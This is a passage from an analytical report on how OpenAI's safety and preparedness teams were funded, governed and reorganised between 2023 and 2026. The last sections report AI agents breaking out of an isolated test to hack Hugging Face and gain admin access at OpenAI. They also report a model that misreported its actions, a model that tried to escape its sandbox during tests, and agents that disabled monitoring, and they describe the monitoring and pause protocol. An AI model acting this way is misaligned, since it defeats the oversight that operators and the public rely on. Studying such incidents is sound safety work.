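The pledge also left unclear who would receive the computing power. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted other groups' work toward the 20%. Nor did the pledge give Superalignment control of its own computing budget. The team had to ask the same executives who supplied everyone else.

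The promise would have been easier to enforce if it had stated a number of chip-hours per quarter, named the recipient and required someone to report the actual figure to the board. The same questions about amount, recipient and reporting apply to the share of computing power that OpenAI moved to safety in 2026.

### What the team received

Leike and Sutskever's departures were public by May 15, 2024. Two days later, Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. In *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, Palazzolo summarized Leike's complaint as too few resources and too little say over the company's work.

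About six people familiar with the Superalignment team told Fortune that it never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The team got a much smaller amount through the regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budget meetings, but management routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. One source said the shortage had prevented the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

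Two years later, the New Yorker put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. If this is a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, it fits the last row of the table. In that case, OpenAI could have argued that it was still on schedule when it closed the team, though few readers of the announcement would have expected such a schedule.

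Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, departing employees could lose vested equity if they criticized the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that he had not known of this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company would change it. The provision helps explain the sources' anonymity, but readers cannot tell how many of them belonged to the team or how often management turned down other research groups. If every group's requests for extra capacity failed, the refusals would reflect a general shortage rather than a particular neglect of safety.

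OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied jointly to Leike, thanking him and writing that safety work had to keep up with "the stakes of each new model". They emphasized rigorous testing of models under development, whereas the Superalignment team had concentrated on future ones. Their reply, as Kahn reports it, did not mention the 20%.

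### The board crisis of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and told Altman the news. Almost all of the company's employees then threatened to leave, and Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the firing. Altman returned within a week. Sutskever lost his seat on the board, as did two of the other directors who had voted against Altman.

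Sutskever was both the team's sponsor and one of its two leaders, so the team lost both at once. Some reports said he still led it from a distance, but Kahn's sources said that he never returned to work, had no access to the team's research and did not direct it after November. Leike stayed, and he knew the work at least as well as Sutskever did. But according to these sources, only Sutskever had enough influence in the company to win arguments over computing power.

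Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage became worse after the crisis, but a sixth said the team had had the same problem from the beginning. The timing is hard to interpret because three days before the board fired Altman, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to the paid version of ChatGPT, as demand exceeded its capacity. A research team that needed many chips would probably have struggled to get them that winter even if Sutskever had still been in the office.

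The crisis may also have weakened safety teams that were not involved in it. Before November, an executive who overruled a safety team at OpenAI had to consider that the directors were willing to dismiss the chief executive. Afterwards, everyone knew that their attempt to do so had failed. According to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker's findings, Altman's allies had filled the board by 2026. In October 2024, however, Brundage described recent additions to the board as steps in the right direction for safety and security.

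### Dismissal, departures and reassignment

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the founding announcement lists as a contributor, left a month before the team's leaders did. In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had fired him and another researcher for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said in an interview that June that he had shared a planning document on safety and security with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He also said he had received an earlier warning for sending board members a memo that criticized the company's protection against spies. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised had led to his dismissal.

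The public cannot settle this dispute without seeing the document. Whatever the reason for the dismissal, colleagues who heard his version had cause to hesitate before taking a concern to the board.

After Leike's resignation, OpenAI told the remaining staff of about 25 that it was closing the team and reassigning them. It folded the work into its broader research, according to a Bloomberg report that Goldman (2024) cites. John Schulman, another cofounder, became scientific lead for alignment. Some of the team's work was still published after the reorganization. In June, former members released a method for finding interpretable concepts inside GPT-4.

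But many of the people left. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to lead similar research, and Schulman followed in August. That month, Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's staff working on AGI safety had gone.

### AGI Readiness and the limits of advice

Miles Brundage spent more than six years at OpenAI, first as a policy researcher and later as head of policy research. His teams started the company's external red teaming program and led the work on its first system cards, the reports that describe a model's tests and risks. He then became senior adviser for AGI readiness and led the AGI Readiness team, which studied whether OpenAI, governments and the rest of society were prepared to manage increasingly powerful systems.

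Brundage resigned in October 2024 and explained his reasons in a post, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He wanted to publish more freely. He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication rules and thought some limits were reasonable, but they had become too restrictive for him. He also wanted to be less biased, and to seem less biased, when he recommended policies for the industry. Finally, he had already told executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. Unlike Leike, he did not accuse the company of withholding resources.

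That last reason shows a weakness of an advisory role. After explaining the gaps, Brundage could only repeat himself or leave, because he had no authority to make anyone close them. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this. He treated whether the company was on track to be ready in time as a separate question and left it open. He did not say in his post which of his recommendations the company had adopted.

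OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team when Miles Brundage left. The team's economists had recently formed their own group under the new chief economist, where their work clearly fit. Other members went to various teams, and Brundage helped transfer some projects to Mission Alignment. A colleague who had worked with him on AI governance resigned soon afterwards because she no longer saw a place for that work at the company. Obsolete's *End of an Era* treats his exit as proof that the old OpenAI was dead, but Brundage still encouraged people to work there, particularly on safety and security.

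### Mission Alignment and the chief futurist

Altman announced on September 25, 2024 that Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2017, would become head of mission alignment. Murati, McGrew and another senior researcher announced their departures the same day. Achiam was supposed to work across the company to make sure that OpenAI, including its culture, was in a position to succeed at its mission. Business Today (2024) interpreted the role as keeping OpenAI true to its broader goals.

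This sounds like a mandate to tell colleagues when they were going wrong. Later descriptions of the job were more modest. An OpenAI event page (2026) describes Achiam's task as "defining and evangelizing the mission". After the team closed, a spokesperson called it a support function that helped employees and the public understand the mission and the effects of AI, according to Tom's Hardware Italia's *OpenAI dismette il team sulla missione aziendale*. The task may have shrunk, or Altman may have described a communications job in grand terms from the start. The task was so vague that even a conscientious head would have struggled to say what counted as success.

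Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed the closure in February 2026. OpenAI called it a normal reorganization at a fast-moving company and said the work would continue throughout the organization, but did not say where the staff had gone.

Achiam became chief futurist. In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, he said he would study how AI might change the world, publish ideas and research, and talk to outside experts. He named one colleague, the physicist Jason Pruet, and had already co-written a paper on international security. He did not mention a budget, a role in reviewing models or a right to be consulted before a release. The job gave him a public audience but apparently no formal authority at OpenAI.

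吕 (2026) wrote in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, published on a Chinese business news site, that Achiam lost the right to review new products before launch when he changed roles. Neither Achiam's own account nor OpenAI's descriptions of his earlier role mention this right, so the claim needs better evidence. Achiam announced in July 2026 that he was leaving and said there was no particular reason. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists his exit among a series of departures from the company's safety and alignment staff.

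### Why the teams closed

Sutskever's loss of influence is the most popular explanation for the end of Superalignment, and it fits the timing well. The team was less than five months old when it lost him, most of Kahn's sources said its position then got worse, and it closed within days of his formal exit. His loss of influence does less to explain why the team didn't receive the computing power it was promised. As the team's sponsor and a board member, Sutskever had four months before the crisis to turn the pledge into a schedule, and according to Kahn's sources there was never a clear way to calculate the promised 20%.

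OpenAI announced a goal, a deadline and a percentage before anyone had settled how to deliver the resources. This differs from the usual opportunity trap because Superalignment had the expertise and mostly avoided interfering with other groups. The company's leaders, rather than the team, moved too early. Their public promise helped recruit researchers, but it also made an ordinary budget dispute look like a broken commitment. One source supports this explanation by tracing the shortage back to the beginning, but no one else described the early months that way.

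OpenAI says that safety research works better when it is spread among the teams that build models. This argument has some merit, because a separate group can spend years on methods that nobody adopts. Altman and Brockman also made a reasonable case for learning from tests of real models. When Schulman left, he wrote that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to alignment research and that he was not leaving for lack of support. His account is important evidence against the theory that management simply stopped caring, because he had recently been in charge of that work.

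OpenAI dissolved both Superalignment and AGI Readiness after their leaders resigned, which looks more like a response to the resignations than a plan. The company did not publish how much computing power the reassigned researchers received. They can still do good research, but none of them is accountable for a four-year deadline, and each now has a manager with other priorities. Altman may also have doubted the approach itself, since he later told the New Yorker, as quoted by Tech Brew, that his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety. A chief executive is entitled to change his mind about a research program, but a company that promised the program a fifth of its computing power should disclose the change.

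The unsettled pledge probably explains Superalignment's shortage better than the loss of Sutskever does, but his loss probably better explains why the team could not survive it. Neither explains the other two closures. AGI Readiness depended heavily on one man who wanted to work elsewhere. Mission Alignment had so little defined work of its own that distributing its staff may have done the company little harm, and OpenAI's description of a routine reorganization is most believable in this case.

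OpenAI later brought some of this work back into one team. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *That Untravell'd World* (2026), Dean Ball announced that he would join OpenAI in July 2026 to lead Strategic Futures, a small new team. Its subjects include catastrophic risk, the effects of AI on jobs, relations with governments and OpenAI's internal governance. AGI Readiness had covered much of this. Ball reports to the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, and his team is supposed to work closely with the legal department and the Preparedness team. The announcement does not mention any right to delay a release.

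## OpenAI's Preparedness team, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness team had a written role in decisions about releasing models, unlike Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. OpenAI announced the team in October 2023 and put Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in charge. The team was supposed to test models for catastrophic dangers, forecast when new dangers would arise, and write and maintain the company's policy for dealing with them. Tejal Patwardhan, who had graduated from Harvard in 2020, was among its first members.

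An OpenAI employee who advertised the new jobs online expected the team to become one of the company's most important for reducing the danger from AGI. A reader asked him whether anyone in senior management would listen if the team concluded in a year or two that OpenAI should stop its AGI research, and whether the company would then stop. If not, the reader suspected "safety-washing". He later complained that he had received no answer. Another participant replied that paying people to study the technology's effects was good in itself, and that a halt at one company would not stop its competitors.

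### Who decided under the 2023 framework

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on December 18, 2023, a month after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman. The framework covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models that act on their own. The Preparedness team rated each model as low, medium, high or critical in each category, both with and without safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored high or lower.

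Decisions then went through four steps:

1. The Preparedness team designed and ran the tests before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled. It sent a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, to management and to the board.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees from across the company, assessed the evidence. Its chair forwarded the case to management with proposed next steps.
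3. The chief executive, or someone he designated, made the decision.
4. The board could review the decision, reverse it or order a different course.

Management appointed the advisory group's members and chair in consultation with the board. OpenAI told the group to recommend measures as targeted and non-disruptive as possible without compromising safety, and described a pause as a last resort. Management could also decide without the group, which could not "filibuster".

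On the ladder of authority, the Preparedness team therefore had a right to advise. The advisory group had little more authority and no right to be consulted. Press reports such as KION's *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models* emphasized the board's power to reverse decisions. But directors can use that power only if they learn of a problem in time and are willing to confront the chief executive. Most of the directors who last confronted Altman had lost their seats.

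Still, the team's ratings carried more weight than ordinary advice. If the team rated a model's risk high, a published rule barred its release. To release it anyway, the chief executive had to dispute the evidence or change the rule, and the procedure required documentation that the board could see. This could give the team some authority even without a veto, as long as nobody else in the company had better evidence about the model.

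### OpenAI's own example

OpenAI illustrated the procedure with a hypothetical model. In the example, the Preparedness team discovers a much more effective way of prompting and calculates that the model will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months, once it finishes training. The team includes this forecast in its report and requests an urgent review, called the fast track.

The advisory group accepts the evidence, and the chief executive agrees. OpenAI may now continue training the model only after safeguards keep the risk at "high" or below, and it must improve its security against theft. The advisory group consults other teams and draws up a plan. The chief executive approves it, and the board does not overrule him. The Preparedness team then tests the model every month and finds the safeguards sufficient, and outside auditors confirm this.

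The team acts at the beginning and end of this example, and the chief executive has to agree twice in between. Everyone agrees both here and in OpenAI's other example, which is about persuasion, so neither covers a chief executive who thinks the team is exaggerating. Under the rules, his decision would stand unless the board intervened.

For more than a year, the Preparedness team could apparently test and report without asking OpenAI to give up a release over severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose such risks. Unilever's Hungarian managers had a similarly quiet start.

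### What changed in April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) left the final decision with the chief executive but changed the work that leads up to it. Every covered model now goes through automated tests before release. OpenAI decides in advance which scores indicate that a model may have become dangerous, and can check the results with "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or red teaming by experts.

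Staff compile the test results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group uses it to judge whether the model has reached the High or Critical threshold or needs more study. A Safeguards Report then lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each and the evidence that they work. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and recommend better ones. The chief executive or his designee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk.

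| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The Preparedness team | "Our team", not identified further |
| When | Before, during and after training | Before release, and during training if forecasts suggest a severe risk |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive or designee |
| Who can reverse the decision | The board | The board, whose Safety and Security Committee can review decisions |
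| Condition for release | A score of medium or lower with safeguards | For High models, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Reports to the board | Monthly | On request, with no fixed interval |

The advisory group can now make a few small decisions itself. It approves the threat models and decides whether the framework applies to a model when that is unclear. But management can still act without the group, and the new version of the framework no longer mentions consulting the board about the group's members.

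The Preparedness team lost more, because the new version of the document no longer named it. The 2023 version had listed the team's duties and let it request an urgent review. A spokesperson said in April 2025 that OpenAI now distributed preparedness work across several teams and had consolidated governance under the advisory group. The team thus lost its written mandate 16 months before the public dispute over whether it still existed.

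Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework. The company now deals with persuasion mainly through usage rules and investigations of misuse. It gave lower priority to safety drills, which it had planned to hold at least once a year. In 2023 it promised independent audits of its ratings, but it now uses outside testers when it considers this warranted and feasible. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall to see an update but accused the company of quietly abandoning a promise to test models that it had fine-tuned for dangerous tasks.

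Other changes were improvements. Previously, OpenAI measured the effect of safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the protected model. A model that refuses every question scores low on those tests, even if a determined user could get around the refusals. The Safeguards Report must instead include evidence about each protection. Employees may also request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, which makes it harder for management to overrule the group without colleagues noticing.

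The automated tests were partly a response to more frequent releases. The Decoder noted that the update followed reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Automation helps a small team keep up, but someone still needs time to investigate a strange result. The framework makes management responsible for providing resources but does not guarantee a minimum number of staff, amount of computing power or days of testing.

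### If a rival releases a dangerous model

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim that it is more protective.

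The clause has a sensible rationale. If attackers can already get equally good help elsewhere, a strict filter at OpenAI may annoy security researchers without protecting anyone. But the requirement that OpenAI remain more protective than its rival is easy to meet when the rival is careless. If OpenAI's filters stopped 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 20%, OpenAI could weaken its filters to 25% and still comply.

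The main protection is then the condition about overall risk, which depends on predicting how much OpenAI's model would help attackers who already have the competitor's. It could help them a lot if it is more capable or easier to use, but otherwise it would add little. The Safety Advisory Group can advise on this, but management decides, probably while a competitor is winning customers. Safety staff who could previously point to a fixed requirement would have to defend it again. Since OpenAI has to announce any change, outsiders would at least have a chance to object.

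### What the board's committee can stop

The board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman was a member until that September, when Zico Kolter, director of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, became chair. *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the four-person committee can halt the release of an AI system it finds unsafe.

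Kolter described this power a little more cautiously, saying the committee can, for example, ask OpenAI to hold back a model until particular safeguards are in place. He would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential.

Under the 2025 framework, the committee can review decisions and demand information, but the board holds the power to reverse decisions. Whether the committee can order a delay or only request one doesn't matter as long as management complies. If management refused, the committee might have to persuade the other directors.

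The committee's position became somewhat more secure in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a central part of their agreements with OpenAI about its new corporate structure. The company promised to put safety and security decisions before financial considerations. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not the for-profit company's, though he may attend all of the for-profit board's meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety. He said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. They also make it harder for OpenAI to abolish the committee quietly, because two state officials now have a reason to ask about it.

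Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee could hire staff. Staff would matter a great deal under Aghion and Tirole's theory, because four part-time overseers without their own testers have to rely on reports from people who work for the management they oversee.

Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from judging the committee's record. The committee may have delayed several models before the public knew of them, or management may fix problems early because it expects objections. Outsiders would see no difference if the committee approved everything.

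### Three heads and a long vacancy

| Period | Head of Preparedness | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Madry | 9 months |
| July 2024 to March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | 8 months |
| March 2025 to February 2026 | Vacant | 10 months |
| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | 5 months |

OpenAI moved Madry to research on AI reasoning in July 2024 without a public announcement. A former senior employee later said Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role there with any power. Candela took over, and Patwardhan managed the daily work. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reports that Lilian Weng, another senior safety executive, shared responsibility for preparedness. She left the company in November 2024.

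In April 2025, Candela revealed that he had given up the job three weeks earlier to become an "intern" on a healthcare team. He later became head of recruiting. OpenAI left the position without a dedicated head for longer than any of the three heads held it.

In December 2025 the company advertised for a successor at $555,000 a year plus equity. "This will be a stressful job," Altman warned in a post quoted in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025). The job was also becoming harder. OpenAI said that month that some of its upcoming models could pose a high cybersecurity risk.

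According to SiliconANGLE, the new head's duties included setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needed more safeguards or restrictions on its release. The framework had not changed, however, so the chief executive could still decide against restrictions that the head had determined were needed. Scandinaro, who came from Anthropic, got the job in February 2026.

The written framework helped preparedness work survive this turnover. OpenAI closed the Superalignment team within days of its leaders' departure, but it kept rating models under the framework even when Preparedness had no head. Candidates to lead the team could also read the company's commitments before accepting the job.

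But someone still has to ask for two more weeks of testing, or notice that researchers have stopped sharing early versions of a model. The radiation staff in Huising's study learned such things over years in the same laboratories. A head who stays eight months may leave just as colleagues start to trust him.

Turnover also affects what a vague rule like "sufficiently minimize" means in practice, because people can't apply it without remembering what the company accepted last time. Members of the Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, though management can reappoint them. The team's heads also changed, while Altman held his position throughout. A newcomer who objected to a release would have had to argue about earlier decisions with the people who made them.

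A vacancy also leaves nobody to defend the mandate when the company revises it. OpenAI published the version without the team's name a few weeks after Candela stepped down. The timing may be a coincidence, since a spokesperson said he had been closely involved in preparing the revision. A former employee recalled that they could never tell what OpenAI had promised about safety, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it. If this was a common experience, publishing the mandate had not made it clear even to OpenAI's own employees.

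### Did OpenAI disband the team?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. According to Engadget's summary of the report, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, OpenAI had assigned areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in separate teams, as part of a streamlining effort before it sold shares to the public.

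OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), a spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". These are the three areas where the 2025 framework requires tests for dangerous capabilities.

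Both sides describe much the same arrangement, in which different senior people are responsible for different dangers. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) first repeated the Financial Times report, then added OpenAI's denial and admitted that it should have asked the company for comment. It treats the division of responsibilities as undisputed and adds that nobody appears to have lost a job. Scandinaro also stayed at OpenAI, and Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports that he now works on the implications of self-improving AI. OpenAI's statement did not contradict this.

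The dispute is about whether these people still form a team. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. In its statement, OpenAI did not name a new head of Preparedness, give the number of employees, or explain whether the three leaders' staff work together. If the three leaders meet regularly under Jain and produce a joint assessment, they could reasonably call themselves a team. If each only reports on his or her own subject, the Financial Times's description is more accurate.

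Their position also depends on who Jain reports to. Earlier in July, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that one executive would take charge of both research and safety. If Jain reports to that executive, unwelcome findings have to pass through someone who is also responsible for finishing new models. The European code of practice recommends separating research from risk monitoring.

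OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European legal requirements, still lists the head of Preparedness among seven people and groups who may propose changes to it. Leaving the position empty probably doesn't violate this provision, because the other six can make proposals.

The same document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on releases. This could give the decision procedure some legal force under California's SB 53, but OpenAI could easily comply because the procedure lets the chief executive make the final decision.

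### The first Critical rating

OpenAI had to apply the framework to a difficult case about a week after the reported change. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), dated August 7, states that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. It paused some of the work on Astra and later restricted access to the model's most dangerous abilities.

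OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on September 1, making Astra the first model the company had placed at the Critical level. An unwelcome finding had reached management and the public within days. This is good evidence that OpenAI could still detect a danger after it divided up the work, although the staff and tests presumably predated the division.

OpenAI was less prepared to respond to the finding. In 2025 it had written that it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that the company had not yet worked out its response. OpenAI had also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra arrived before the update.

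By August 18, some training and testing of Astra met new security requirements, while many other workloads remained paused, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Whether this amounted to halting development depends on whether the new requirements count as the missing standard, which the framework leaves to management to judge. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not said who made the August decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether management followed its safety staff's advice or went beyond it.

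OpenAI announced in the August 18 post that it would "evolve" the framework, which several news outlets described as a rewrite. It does not appear to have published a new version by early November. On November 5 it rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical and released it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. This shows that OpenAI was still using the ratings. It shows little about whether the people who make them are independent, because customers wanted the model for its ability to find and exploit security flaws.

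### One central team or several owners

Someone has to add up the risks across all three areas. Suppose each of the three leaders accepts a model if its chance of causing severe harm in their area is at most 2%, and the chance for Astra's successor is just under 2% in each area. All three leaders would approve it, but if the risks are independent, the total chance of severe harm is almost 6%. A central team could notice this and ask whether anyone had meant to accept that much risk.

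Dangers can also reinforce each other. OpenAI warned in 2025 that a model skilled at hacking and able to work for long periods on its own might get past the company's monitoring, and so undermine its ability to control every other risk. An expert on cybersecurity and an expert on self-improvement might each recognize only part of this risk. A central team with its own head also gives employees and regulators a person to hold responsible.

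On the other hand, biology and hacking require different tests, experts and safeguards, so a generalist in charge of both may add little. Specialists may also achieve more when they work alongside the people building a model, which was the best argument for breaking up Meta's responsible AI team. The Next Web points out that warnings sent to a central team can end up being filed rather than acted on. Many of the responsible AI teams described earlier had this problem.

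A company can combine the two approaches, as Microsoft did when it placed security advisers with its developers and had a separate team conduct the final review. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group would have to be the separate reviewer. It receives the reports on every kind of danger and can request further tests or independent expert opinions. But its members are company leaders appointed by management, and they mostly assess evidence that others produce. If OpenAI keeps three separate owners, it could give the group a few permanent testers and let them report directly to Kolter's committee.

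## OpenAI's safety staff after the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In 2002, Microsoft's security staff gained influence because computer worms had embarrassed the company. OpenAI's safety staff had a similar opportunity after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's computers in July 2026. Over the next few months, OpenAI interrupted training several times and withheld a model it had planned to release. It also dismissed three well-known safety researchers, and another safety employee resigned and publicly criticized the company.

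### The attack and the merger of safety with research

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They ran code on its production servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI disclosed it on July 21. Sam Altman later said the attack had caused the company's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy, as quoted in Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*.

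Shortly before it announced the attack, OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over his job on an interim basis. The change became public on July 10, eleven days before OpenAI announced the attack, so it was probably not a reaction to the attack.

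The merger creates the conflict of interest that the European code of practice tries to avoid, but an executive in charge of both safety and research can also halt a training run without having to persuade a colleague. OpenAI's August pauses took place under this arrangement, which is some evidence against the view that the merger silenced the safety staff.

### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI had restricted one model before it announced the attack. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

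After the attack, OpenAI held back much more:

| When in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | Who explained it publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the attack | Research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access | Unsigned company post |
| For two weeks in the summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Unsigned company post, and Altman on X |
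| Until August 28 | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Unsigned company posts |
| From August 7 | Work on the Astra model that did not meet new security requirements | Unsigned company posts |
| September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, in an essay |
| September 28 | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Saachi Jain |

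In its August 18 post, OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused great cost and delays to frontier research. It was moving projects into more secure environments one at a time, starting with safety and alignment. Some safety researchers may therefore have been able to use Astra before colleagues in other groups.

The Critical cybersecurity rating delayed GPT-6 Astra and restricted its use but didn't prevent the release. On September 1, OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected organizations and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

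OpenAI supported its decision with its own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would still have to catch the remaining one in twelve or so. OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks, along with a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. However, a model may behave better in a test than elsewhere, particularly if it recognizes the test.

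OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that safety findings mattered, because the company had planned to put the model into its main products within weeks. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests, and in some of them did not accurately disclose what it had done. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", or in how it told users about its work.

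An agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is also a bad product, so the safety staff may not have faced much commercial resistance. A harder case would be a model that customers love but that is dangerous mainly to other people. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it.

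### Who made these decisions

OpenAI described each decision in the table without naming the person who made it, and its posts use "we" throughout. Jain explained why GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, but this does not show that Jain could have blocked it alone, because the Preparedness Framework leaves the final decision to the chief executive or his designee.

Altman has spoken about pauses as if he were responsible for them. In August he wrote on X that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outstripped safety work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). He also told Fortune magazine that he would be happy to apologize to investors for a decision that was extremely bad for them financially and good for humanity. If he did make these decisions, he provided the authority, much as Bill Gates did at Microsoft, and acted on evidence from the safety staff.

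Research leaders also seem to have moved closer to the safety staff's views. In September, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argued that no developer should keep scaling at maximum speed (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). As in Aghion and Tirole's model, safety staff get the decisions they want more often when leaders agree with them, even if their rights stay the same. But they would lose this advantage if Pachocki changed his mind or left.

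### New powers over training

The safety staff's clearest gain in formal authority is over training runs and tests already under way. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine its reasoning and actions. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

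This rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags something concerning, so a dangerous activity should stop within about an hour, whereas the attack on Hugging Face lasted about 60 hours. On the ladder of authority, the rule counts as a right to stop work, but the safety team shares that right with two others, and OpenAI has not explained what happens if they disagree.

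The rule also depends on working monitors. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

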